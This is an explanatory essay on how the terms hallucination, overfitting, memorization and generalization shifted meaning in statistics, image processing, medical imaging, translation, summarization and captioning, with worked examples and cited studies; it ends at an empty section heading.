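# How hallucination, overfitting, memorization and generalization changed meaning across machine learning and public debate

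## Training, testing and what counts as a failure

People use the terms hallucination, overfitting, memorization and generalization to describe how well or badly a machine learning system performs. Statisticians, engineers who work on images or text, privacy researchers, judges and journalists all use some of these terms, often with different meanings. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of a system and still reach opposite verdicts on it.

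Suppose a program called an image classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds, such as cats, trucks and ships. Its builders developed it on 1,000 photographs, and it labels all of them correctly, but it mislabels 80 of 1,000 new photographs, or 8%. Of four people who read these figures, one calls the classifier overfitted, another says it memorized its photographs, a third says it generalizes well, and the fourth asks which new photographs the builders used.

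### Two error rates and the gap between them

The classifier is an example of a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (here the colours of the pixels) into an output (here one of ten labels). The output also depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A modern model may have millions or billions of them. Training, or fitting, automatically adjusts the parameters little by little so that the model's outputs better match the labels people have attached to a collection of examples, called the training data. The builders set aside a second collection, the test set, and use it only to check how the finished model does on examples it was not trained on.

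The share of wrong outputs on the training data is the training error, 0% here. The share on the test set is the test error, 8%. Subtracting one from the other gives the generalization gap:

generalization gap = test error − training error = 8% − 0% = 8 percentage points

Textbooks define the gap more abstractly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as Δ(f) = R(f) − R_S(f). Here R_S(f) is the average loss of the model f on its training sample S, and R(f) is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Loss is the penalty the researcher assigns to a bad output. If each mislabelled image counts as one point, the average loss is the error rate. Nobody can compute R(f), because that would take an endless supply of photographs, so researchers use the test error to estimate it. With 1,000 test images, the estimate is fairly accurate. If the true error rate is 8%,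 chance in the choice of images will shift the measured rate by less than about 1.7 percentage points in 19 cases out of 20.

The term "generalization error" has no settled meaning. The same textbook gives it as another name for the gap. Iain Murray and Arno Onken's University of Edinburgh course notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, use it for R(f) itself. So does *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, which also writes the gap with the opposite sign. A model with 5% training error and 8% test error therefore has a generalization error of about 3% by the first definition and about 8% by the second. For the classifier above, both definitions give the same number because its training error is zero.

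The person who calls the classifier overfitted is comparing its 8% test error with its perfect score on the training images, while the person who says it generalizes well is comparing the same 8% with the 90% error expected from guessing among ten equally common labels. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses "overfitting" in the first sense, for a large gap between training and test performance, though there are competing definitions. A perfect training score with an imperfect test score is not unusual. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* treats as strong generalization the results of a network with about 1.6 million parameters that makes no errors on its 50,000 training images and labels between 86% and 89% of its test images correctly, depending on which precautions against overfitting its builders use.

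The remark about memorization is based on the perfect score on the training images, not on the test set. Whether that score is enough to show memorization depends on how the speaker defines the word.

### Which new images

The question about the photographs matters because R(f) is an average over examples from one distribution, meaning the kinds of examples a source produces and how often it produces each. The test error predicts a model's future performance only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the model will be used on. Murray and Onken call that match "a big assumption, that's usually wrong". Researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a model is later used on differ in kind from its training data.

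Many of the examples come from medicine. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a model fitted to tissue images from one hospital on images from other hospitals, where the patients, sample staining and imaging equipment differ. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), classifiers of fetal ultrasound images lost accuracy on images from a second site, and lost more on images from Africa taken with a less advanced scanner.

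A shift can also escape the people who collect the data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipe as closely as they could, down to the source of the images and the instructions to the labellers. Accuracy fell anyway, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. One widely used network went from 93.5% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10, which more than doubles its error rate. The researchers split the change into three parts: the effect of years of tuning models to the old test set, the effect of a difference between the old images and the new, and luck in the draw of the new ones. Luck could explain a point or two at most. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the later models, which had had the most opportunity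 to profit from tuning, lost less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues therefore put most of the drop down to slightly harder images. (Their name for the part due to luck is "generalization gap", and the training data do not enter into it at all.)

The core of a benchmark is a shared test set on which many groups compare their models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gives a shorter recipe of splitting the data and ranking the models on the test set. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score estimates R(f) if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. Weaker conditions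 may also be sufficient.

A benchmark can meet those conditions and still count the wrong things as errors. ImageNet records one label per image, although about a fifth of its images have several plausible ones. To compensate, its best-known competition let a model make five guesses and accepted the answer if any of them matched. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model succeeds if it guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but fails if it guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

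### Text without an answer key

Language models, the models behind chatbots, work on text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the input "The capital of Germany is" should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, a process that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a loop. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the likely tokens even likelier and the text more predictable. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, occasionally including "Bonn". The probabilities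 come from pretraining, which compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Alignment training then changes them to favour responses that people prefer, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains.

During pretraining, the right answer to each prediction is the token that comes next in the training text. If the text reads "The capital of Germany is a large city", the right token after "is" is "a", and "Berlin" counts as an error. Once the model is in use, nobody has yet written the continuation of a new conversation, so the output has to be checked against something else, such as a document, an encyclopedia or an expert's answer. Many wordings may be acceptable. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) observes that one or a few reference answers cannot cover the possible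 outputs of an open-ended task.

Open-ended tasks are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered queries that real users had sent to a chatbot and found 26,070 open-ended ones, which have many acceptable responses, and 8,817 closed ones. They then had 25 people judge each pair in a set of responses to open-ended queries, and the judges often disagreed about which response was better. Some outputs are still plainly wrong, such as "Paris" as the capital of Germany. A poem about Berlin may also contain a false date, but there is no error rate for the poem as a whole.

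### Who uses the words

Statisticians and learning theorists want to know when a low error on the training sample, R_S(f), is good evidence of a low expected error on new data, R(f), so the failures they study are mostly those of a fitted model or the procedure that fitted it. Computer vision researchers work with images as inputs and sometimes as outputs. In language processing the output is text, and the usual tasks, such as translation and summarization, start from a source document that a checker can compare with the result.

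Privacy and security researchers ask whether an outsider can get a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, such as someone's telephone number. Theorists also use the word "memorization", but the two groups' interests have little else in common. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) divides earlier work on language models along these lines, into studies mainly about privacy and copyright and studies of how memorization develops during training.

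Evaluators, who build and run benchmarks, need a definition precise enough to score but often lack one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, mostly from leading conferences. About half of the articles presenting them discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and nearly all had at least one weakness. Many relied on contested or unclear definitions of what they measured, according to a summary of the review in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

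In copyright cases, courts have to fit "memorization" and "training" to legal terms. Both words have an everyday meaning and a precise technical one, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that the same is true of the legal terms "fair use", "transformative" and even "copy". The paper recommends keeping such terms and arguing about them on their technical merits. Journalists can do this less easily, because their readers may know only the everyday meanings.

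### Telling one sense from another

Most of the senses that these groups use differ in what the output is compared with, what is counted (a word, an answer or a whole model), and whether the thing named is wanted.

An output's reference standard is what the output is compared with, which may be a source document, an image, the training data, a test set or the world. When writers don't state the standard, opposite terms can describe the same outputs. A slogan among machine learning researchers is that generalization is hallucination, and *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* (2025) calls this "vacuously true" if both words just mean predictions outside the training set. By that definition, all 1,000 of the classifier's labels for new photographs are both generalizations and hallucinations. Only a comparison with the correct labels separates the 920 right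 ones from the 80 wrong ones.

If an image classifier mislabels 80 images, it has made 80 errors. Overfitting is a property of the whole model, so it can't be assigned to particular images among the 80. In text, errors can be counted by word or by answer, among other units. A 300-word answer with one wrong date has an error rate of about 0.3% by word and 100% by answer.

The valence of a sense is whether it treats the thing as wanted or unwanted. Dive into Deep Learning compares two students preparing for an exam. Ellie memorizes the answers to past papers and recalls them perfectly. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% right on both old and new questions. Ellie does better if the examiners reuse old questions, but she may have nothing to write if the questions are new. She has memorized the same answers in both cases, so the value of memorizing them depends on the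 exam.

### How meanings change

Historical linguists sort changes of meaning into kinds, and Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, arrange several of these as opposite directions along a few scales. One scale is breadth. A word broadens when its new range of application includes the old one: Middle English "dogge" meant a dog of a particular breed. It narrows when the new range is only a part of the old, as when "meat", once any food, came to mean edible flesh. (Linguists also call broadening "generalization", which adds one more sense to a crowded word.)

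Words can also change in valence, which is how negative or positive they are. "Knave" once meant a boy servant and became negative, while "knight", which also meant a boy or servant, became positive. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) gives the example of "nice", which went from "foolish" to "pleasant". Baes and colleagues measure this change by how pleasant people find the words that appear near a given word. For a technical term, the tone of nearby words matters less than whether its users are trying to produce the thing it names or get rid of it, so a change of valence here means a change in that aim.

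A word's range of meaning and its positive or negative connotations can change separately, and a word can gain a new sense without losing an old one. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), a collection for testing software that detects changes of meaning, records whether a word gained a sense between two periods, lost one, or did neither. When a word gains a sense and loses none, two groups can keep using it differently for years, each correctly by its own conventions.

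Broadening the definition of a failure can also raise the measured failure rate. Suppose the classifier's builders decide to count a correct label as an error if the model gave it a probability below 60%, and this applies to 70 of the new photographs. The test error rises from 8% to 15%, although the model's parameters are unchanged.

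## Hallucination as a technique in image processing

Engineers who work on images first used "hallucination" for a technique in which a program deliberately supplies detail that its input lacks. Some still use it that way. In medical imaging, the word came to describe a danger, because the added detail might be a tumour that the patient doesn't have.

### Fingerprints from random input

An early example is *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986), the doctoral thesis that Eric Mjolsness submitted to the California Institute of Technology in September 1985. Fingerprints are matched by their minutiae, mostly the points where a ridge ends or branches. A complete print has 50 to 150 minutiae, and about twelve are enough to establish a match. But sweat pores leave holes in the ridges, and stray bridges connect neighboring ridges, so a raw print contains many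 false minutiae. Mjolsness wanted a neural network that would turn a noisy print into a clean one.

The network consisted of units that were each either on or off. A unit added up the signals it received from other units, weighted by connection strength, and switched on if the total reached a threshold. The units repeated this until none of them changed, and the final pattern was the output. Mjolsness set the connection strengths with a formula, adjusted by hand so that the network would settle into patterns resembling ridges and valleys.

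In the first stage of the plan, which Mjolsness called "hallucination", the network had to turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns. The second stage was to modify the network so that a real print would produce a clean pattern close to the original. The first-stage patterns don't belong to any finger, so they can't misrepresent one. Mjolsness judged them by eye, looking for stripes of various widths.

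The second stage worked poorly. In an early test, Mjolsness started the network from an artificial striped image, and it settled into stripes unrelated to that image, which would have been a good result in the first stage. Mjolsness then let the image influence the units throughout the run instead of only at the start, and tried the network on 20-by-20-pixel windows from a real fingerprint. The network found the direction of the ridges but removed very little noise, and it left a false bridge in one window.

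### Adding pixels to a face

The use that later researchers in computer vision usually cite is Baker and Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University, which the two followed with a conference paper of the same title (2000). They may have arrived at the word independently. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, looked for a citation of Mjolsness in their work and found none. (In text processing, Tait had already used the word for an error in 1982.)

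Baker and Kanade were interested in surveillance cameras, which cover a wide area from a distance and so record very small faces. Their program can enlarge a face eightfold in each direction, from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, which increases the total from 192 pixels to 12,288.

The difficulty is easier to see in a fourfold enlargement of an image of 24 by 32 pixels. Each pixel of the small image covers a block of 16 pixels in the large one, and apart from camera noise its brightness is their average. If the average is 120, all 16 pixels may have a brightness of 120, as on a smooth cheek, or eight may have 100 and eight 140, as at the edge of an eyebrow. The small image fits both equally well. Standard enlargement methods such as cubic B-spline interpolation fill in the missing detail with smooth transitions, which blurs the face.

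Baker and Kanade's program takes the missing edges from other people's faces. They used 596 frontal photographs of 278 people and marked the eyes and the tip of the nose by hand, so that the software could line the faces up. The program then works as follows:

1. Shrink every photograph in the collection to the size of the input.
2. For each pixel of the large image, find the place in the input that covers it, and describe the pattern of light and dark there.
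3. Find the photograph whose shrunken version has the most similar pattern at the same place.
4. Go to the full-size version of that photograph and copy its gradient at the pixel, meaning how much the brightness changes from there to the neighbouring pixels.
5. Compute the large image that best fits both the copied gradients and the input.

The last step minimizes a sum of two penalties. If G is the large image, the program looks for the G with the smallest value of

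(1/2σ²) Σ (input pixel − average of its block in G)² + (1/2τ²) Σ (gradient of G − copied gradient)²

The first sum runs over the pixels of the small image and is large if shrinking G wouldn't reproduce the input. The second runs over the horizontal and vertical gradients of the large image and is large if G departs from the edges that the program copied. The constant σ² is the expected size of the camera noise, and τ² is the expected size of the copying errors. A smaller constant gives its penalty more weight. Because the program chooses a photograph separately for each pixel, a single face can contain edges from many people.

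To test the program, Baker and Kanade shrank photographs of 100 people, enlarged them again and compared the results with the originals. Each time, they left the test photograph out of the training collection. They measured the root-mean-square error, a kind of average difference in brightness per pixel, and found that it fell as the collection grew. With about 5,000 training images, including slightly shifted copies of the photographs, the program did worse than cubic B-spline interpolation on almost none of the test faces. It did worse than interpolation on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes, because they had trained it only on faces.

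"The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," Baker and Kanade write, and they mean all of the additional pixels. A copied edge may fall exactly where the person's eyebrow is or several pixels away, but either way it came from somebody else's photograph. They use the word for where the detail came from and measure its accuracy separately, as error. One of their graphs plots the error of their own method as a curve labelled "Hallucination", so a low curve means that the hallucination is good. Someone who thinks of a hallucination as an error in itself could easily misread that graph. Pearson, who argues that the older sense would suit chatbots better, also notes that this sense covers the whole output as well as the process.

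In later work, *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, Baker and Kanade (2002) proved that requiring the enlarged image to shrink back to the input gives less and less useful information as the enlargement grows. At high enough factors, methods that add only a preference for smoothness produce overly smooth pictures, however many small images of the same scene they combine, so the detail has to come from elsewhere. They called their alternative a "hallucination or recogstruction algorithm", from recognition and reconstruction, and applied it to printed text as well as faces.

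Baker and Kanade acknowledged in their 2000 paper that enlargement adds no new information, so a recognition program could in theory do as well with the small image. But they expected someone asked whether they had seen a person before to be "much more confident" with the large image. They listed this as a benefit, though they had not yet tested whether the enlarged faces improved recognition. With a witness to a crime, it could be a serious drawback, because the large image would raise the witness's confidence without adding evidence about the suspect.

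### Invented examples and invented proteins

Other researchers used hallucination to make training data. In *Low-shot Visual Recognition by Shrinking and Hallucinating Features*, Hariharan and Girshick (2016) tried to teach an image classifier a new category from as little as one photograph. If the only photograph of a bird species shows it perched on a branch, the classifier may treat perching as a fixed trait of the species. But the classifier has already been trained on photographs of many other species both perched and in flight, and the difference between perched and flying birds is much the same for all those species.

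Hariharan and Girshick therefore trained a second network to complete analogies. It receives a perched bird and a flying bird of a familiar species, plus the perched bird of the new species, and produces an approximation of the new bird in flight. Its inputs and outputs are features, the lists of numbers that the classifier computes from images, so it doesn't generate a picture of the flying bird. If the new category has n real examples and the researchers want at least k, the program adds k − n hallucinated ones and trains the classifier on the mixture.

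Adding hallucinated examples raised accuracy on new categories by 15 percentage points when the classifier had one real example of each and was allowed five guesses per image. Changing how the classifier learned its features raised accuracy by 9 points on its own, and combining the two raised it by 18. Hariharan and Girshick didn't expect the hallucinated examples to be as good as real ones, and the examples didn't have to match any particular bird. They were useful if they helped the classifier label real photographs correctly, so hallucination here was a means to better generalization.

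Protein designers took up the word too. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, started from random chains, for which a shape-predicting network gave only vague predictions. Their software made random changes to a chain and favoured those that sharpened the prediction, until the network predicted a definite shape. The researchers then produced 129 of the designs in bacteria, and 27 gave proteins whose measurements were consistent with the predicted shapes. They worked out the detailed structures of three, which closely matched the predictions. As with Mjolsness's stripes, the process began with random input, but here a laboratory could check whether the invented protein had the predicted shape.

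Researchers have continued to use "hallucination" in its positive sense since chatbots arrived. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* that researchers use hallucination to generate realistic images and to improve generalization. They list enlarging images, filling in missing parts of a picture, and creating new training examples, and they cite work from 2025 for the last of these. In the same passage they report that hallucination is usually unwanted when a model has to describe or detect what an image shows, because there it means reporting objects that aren't present.

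### When a patient depends on the picture

Doctors take different kinds of scan of the same body part because each shows some tissues better than others. A program that translated one kind into another would save a scan. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed how such a program can add or remove a tumour when translating between two kinds of brain MRI, Flair and T1.

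One of the methods they tested, CycleGAN, trains a translator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish translated images from real T1 images. The translator improves by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. This pushes its output towards the distribution of the real T1 images in the training data. If all of those come from healthy people, the discriminator can use a tumour to identify an image as translated, so the translator learns to leave tumours out.

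CycleGAN has a safeguard against changes of this kind. It also trains a second translator in the opposite direction and penalizes any difference between the original scan and the scan after it has been translated and translated back. This safeguard can fail because the first translator can encode what it removed in the T1 image, and the second can use that information to restore it.

Cohen and colleagues worked with 1,700 synthetic brain images, half of them with tumours. They set aside 300 for testing and used the rest to build eleven training sets, in which the share of T1 images with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three methods on each set, producing 33 models. A separate classifier then labelled each translated test image as showing a tumour or not.

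With CycleGAN, the classifier diagnosed tumours in a larger share of images when a larger share of the T1 training images contained them, although the test patients were always the same. Diagnoses varied less with a second method, which trains on pairs of Flair and T1 images of the same brain. The third method has no discriminator and only minimizes the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true T1 image. It had the fewest problems, but it failed on tumours if its training images contained none.

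The classifier was right only 80% of the time on the test set, so its counts are rough. Cohen and colleagues also compared the translated images with the true T1 images and found tumours that shrank or grew even when the classifier was correct. They concluded that doctors shouldn't interpret translated images without tools to verify the translation. They didn't object to using the same methods to make extra training data for another model, which is close to what Hariharan and Girshick did.

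Cohen and colleagues were writing when it was still unsettled whether "hallucination" meant something good or bad. They write of "unwanted feature hallucination", and the adjective would be unnecessary if every hallucination were unwanted. They also broadened the term to include the removal of a real tumour, whereas in psychology a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there.

The meaning of "hallucination" had changed more than the techniques had. Baker and Kanade's program and CycleGAN both use other images to fill in an image, and both can produce a convincing result that is wrong about the individual. Baker and Kanade measured how far their results were from the true faces, but they called the pixels hallucinated however accurate they were. Once diagnoses depended on the images, researchers began to call added detail a hallucination only if it did not match the patient's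 body.

That raised the question of how to tell invented structure from ordinary error. In *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) approached it through the mathematics of scanners, which record indirect measurements that software uses to compute an image. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 240. The pixels may be 120 and 120, or 100 and 140. The second pair differs from the first by −20 and +20, which cancel out in the sum, so the scanner cannot detect the difference. Mathematicians call the part of an image that the scanner cannot detect its null component. The software has to fill it in from its prior, meaning its built-in or learned assumptions about what such images look like.

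If the true pixels are 140 and 100 and the software returns 100 and 140, its answer fits the measured sum of 240, and the whole error lies in the null component. If noise makes the scanner record 250 instead of 240, the resulting error comes from the measurement. Bhadra and colleagues split images into the two components and drew "hallucination maps", which show where the prior has introduced false structure. Finding the error in the null component requires knowing the true object. Bhadra and colleagues knew it because they ran computer simulations, but a hospital has only the scan.

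Chen and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as output that conflicts either with what the model was given or with "established world knowledge". Their medical examples include a model that describes an X-ray of lungs affected by COVID-19 as showing healthy lungs, and one that produces an abdominal X-ray when the user asked for a chest X-ray. Their definition would also cover the added tumours in Cohen and colleagues' work, because the original Flair scan shows a healthy brain.

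It is less clear whether Chen and colleagues' definition covers a small false tumour in the null component of a reconstructed scan. Such a tumour is consistent with everything the scanner measured, and its size and location may be medically ordinary. It is clearly a hallucination under Bhadra and colleagues' definition, but under Chen and colleagues' it is one only if "world knowledge" includes the true state of this patient's brain.

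## Hallucination as an error in text generation

In text processing, "hallucination" has meant an error since its first known use. John Tait, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, applied it in 1982 to a program that misread the texts it was supposed to summarize. That was 17 years before Baker and Kanade's report on faces. Pearson reviewed early papers on text and images and found that the term had a very different history in each field.

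### A program that found what it expected

The program was FRUMP, an early summarizer from Yale University. As Tait's conference paper *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers* (1982) explained, FRUMP checked whether a text followed one of its ready-made patterns. A pattern for earthquakes, for example, might include a place, a magnitude and a number of casualties. If a program of this kind is given a report that an election "shook the capital", it may apply the earthquake pattern and report an earthquake in the capital.

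Tait called this problem "the hallucination of matches", because FRUMP would "see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations", whatever the input actually contained. In the passage that Pearson quotes, Tait was most bothered by the lack of any warning, and didn't consider a system robust if it could get a text completely wrong without showing any difficulty. Tait thought it would probably be better for the system to produce no analysis and indicate that it couldn't process the text, which researchers who test chatbots now call abstention.

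Tait's own summarizer, Scrabble, chose its patterns more cautiously. Suppose a text describes a man who takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" activates every pattern that involves food, such as eating in a restaurant, shopping in a supermarket and preparing a meal in a kitchen. Scrabble then drops any pattern with more failed predictions than successful ones. The restaurant pattern doesn't predict the shelf, so Scrabble drops it first. The kitchen pattern predicts the shelf but not the basket, so Scrabble keeps it until the man pays, which is its second failure. Only the supermarket pattern is left.

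Scrabble also copied material into the summary almost unchanged when no pattern had predicted it. Tait's thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, explains that it did this because unexpected material is likely to be the most important part of a text. A program that keeps only predicted material will leave that part out even if it has chosen the right pattern.

FRUMP erred while analysing a text, whereas later researchers mostly use "hallucination" for what a system writes. But most of them adopted Tait's reference standard, the input text.

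### Invented web addresses

A later use, which many histories mention, described text generated without an input text to compare it with. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI later that year, published a blog post about small language models that wrote text one character at a time, including one he had trained on Wikipedia articles. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) recounts that he used the word for the way such a model could generate web addresses that don't exist.

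The model had learned from real addresses what an address looks like, and nobody had asked it for a working one. A reader could tell that an address was invented only by looking for it on the web. Karpathy reported this more as a curiosity than as a fault, and used the same word for pages of imitation algebraic geometry from another model. A third model, trained on a list of 8,000 baby names, produced mostly new names, with about 90% not on the list. The process was the same in each case, but a new name can't be false in the way that an address leading nowhere can.

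### Translations cut loose from their source

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues again judged translations against the input, defining hallucinations as those "completely untethered from the source material". They found such translations easy to produce with a simple search. Most later papers cite this work as "Lee et al.", after co-author Katherine Lee.

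The search relied on an adjusted form of BLEU, a score that measures how many words and short phrases one text shares with another. *Hallucination*, an online summary of the research, describes the steps, which the team applied to a standard set of German sentences for translation into English:

1. Translate each sentence, and discard those whose translation is already poor (an adjusted score of 0.09 or less).
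2. Insert one extra token into the German sentence, at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or at a random place in the middle. The token may be common, rare, in between or a punctuation mark.
3. Translate the altered sentence.
4. Count a hallucination if the new translation has almost no words in common with the old one (a score of 0.01 or less).

Suppose a system correctly translates "Der Zug fährt um acht ab" as "The train leaves at eight", but returns "Members approved next year's budget" after somebody adds a stray word to the German. The second output would count as a hallucination.

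The researchers could trigger a hallucination in 73% of the sentences when the system always chose the most probable next token, and in 48% when it used beam search, which tracks several candidate translations at once. A small transformer, a newer design, hallucinated about 15% of the time. Training on altered sentences reduced the rate more than the other remedies they tried, but it protected the system mainly against the types of token and the positions used in training.

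The researchers searched for insertions that made the system hallucinate, and 73% is the share of sentences for which they found one, not the share of ordinary translations that were hallucinations. Their score also differs slightly from their definition. The definition compares a translation with its source, but the score compares it with another translation, which is easier to automate. The first step discards any translation that already had nothing to do with its source before a token was inserted, so such translations are never counted.

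A hallucination did not have to be a false statement either. The researchers included ungrammatical output that repeats itself, output that skips to the end of the sentence, and output that stays largely in German, which may still be true.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives some evidence that "untethered" describes what happens inside these systems. It estimates how much each source word and each word already written contributes to the next word of a translation. When the model hallucinated, the source words contributed little. The cut-offs were 20 BLEU points for an acceptable original translation and 3 for a hallucination. The earlier experiment used different cut-offs, so the two counts of hallucinations can't be compared directly.

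Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also studied hallucinations that occur without any tampering, which they called natural. Some are detached (fluent but unrelated to the source) and others are oscillatory (repeating the same phrase). To find a cause, they added 21,000 faulty sentence pairs to a training set of 160,000. In one experiment, 21 source sentences appeared 1,000 times each, with a different unrelated translation each time. When the model translated those sentences again, it very often repeated phrases. In another experiment, 21 translations each appeared with 1,000 unrelated source sentences, which led to many natural hallucinations. The faulty pairs made little difference to the models' scores on an ordinary test set, so a good average score is weak evidence that a translation system doesn't hallucinate.

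Raunak and colleagues also found that hallucination was connected to memorization. They measured how much better a model translated a sentence if that sentence had been in its training data. Small changes to a sentence produced hallucinations more often when this improvement was larger. The same sentences were thus prone to both memorization and hallucination, which can look like opposites because one is too close to the training data and the other too far from any data.

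Natural hallucinations are rarer in translation than hallucinations are in summarization and question answering. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) suggests that this is because translation leaves a system less freedom. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the fields define hallucination differently. Translation researchers usually reserve the word for the most extreme failures, while a few words can be enough for a summary to count as hallucinated.

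### True, but not in the article

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) divided hallucinations in summaries into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source document, while extrinsic hallucinations add information that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an imaginary company, TechCorp. A news article reports that TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, that analysts had expected $2.3 billion, and that the chief executive blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia. A summary of the article gives the right revenue, but its claims that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised the company's strong performance are intrinsic hallucinations.

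Suppose another summary contains the sentence "TechCorp blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia, a region that includes Vietnam." The article doesn't mention Vietnam, so the last five words are an extrinsic hallucination by the standard of faithfulness, which is agreement with the source. They are still correct by the standard of factuality, which is agreement with the world, because Vietnam is in Southeast Asia. If the summary had named Mongolia instead, it would have failed both standards. If the article had wrongly put Mongolia in Southeast Asia, a summary that repeated the mistake would have been faithful but not factual.

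A true statement in a summary can count as an error if it isn't in the article, because people read a summary to find out what the article says. Somebody who quotes the remark about Vietnam as part of the article will be wrong. A checker who has only the article also can't tell whether Vietnam or Mongolia is correct.

Some researchers therefore use the term "factual hallucination" for added content that is correct but not in the source. The term sounds contradictory to people who learned the word "hallucination" from chatbots. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, explains this usage and classifies the errors it studies as non-factual.

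The word "extrinsic" hasn't kept a single meaning either. For Liu and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that nobody can verify from the source, though it may be true. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use much the same definition in one place, but their history of the term defines it as output that ignores the source altogether. *FFE-Hallu* defines it as information that known facts don't support, and HalluLens, a benchmark from 2025, measures it against the model's training data. The remark about Vietnam is extrinsic by Liu and colleagues' definition. It doesn't fit the definition in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' history, since the rest of the sentence follows the article, or the one in *FFE-Hallu*, since it is a known fact. It isn't extrinsic by HalluLens's standard either if the training data cover the geography of Southeast Asia, as those of any large language model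 surely do.

### An object that isn't in the photograph

Image captioning combines vision and language. A program receives a photograph and writes a sentence about it, so the source is an image and the output is text. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) studied captions that mention objects missing from the photograph, and measured them with CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has one version that counts objects and one that counts sentences:

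CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

For example, a photograph of a cat on a sofa might have the caption "A cat sits on a sofa next to a laptop". The caption mentions three objects, and the laptop isn't in the photograph, so CHAIR_i is 1/3. Suppose a second photograph has the accurate caption "A dog runs along a beach with a ball". If the beach counts as scenery rather than an object, the two captions mention five objects in total, so CHAIR_i is 1/5, or 20%. CHAIR_s is 1/2, or 50%, because one of the two captions has a hallucinated object.

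CHAIR only covers objects. If the cat is black and the caption describes it as white, neither score changes. Chen and colleagues count that as an attribute-level hallucination, and they add a scene level for mistakes such as putting one object to the left of another when it is on the right. CHAIR also ignores omissions. The caption "A cat" gets a perfect score even though it leaves out the sofa, so a captioning program can improve its score by writing less. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, counted the disappearance of a tumour from a brain scan as a hallucination.

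Even counting objects is hard, because software has to recognize that "couch" and "sofa" mean the same thing and that a hot dog isn't a dog. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report the criticism that CHAIR is unstable because it needs complex hand-written rules to match words exactly.

Baker and Kanade used "hallucination" for every pixel they added to a face. In image captioning, the word covers only objects that the caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain. If a caption mentions a cat, a sofa and a laptop, and the picture shows only the cat and the sofa, the laptop is a hallucination.

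The negative sense has since spread from describing pictures to generating them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that produces an image of pears when asked for peaches. They call the image a hallucination because it doesn't match the request, however realistic it looks.

### From the source to the world

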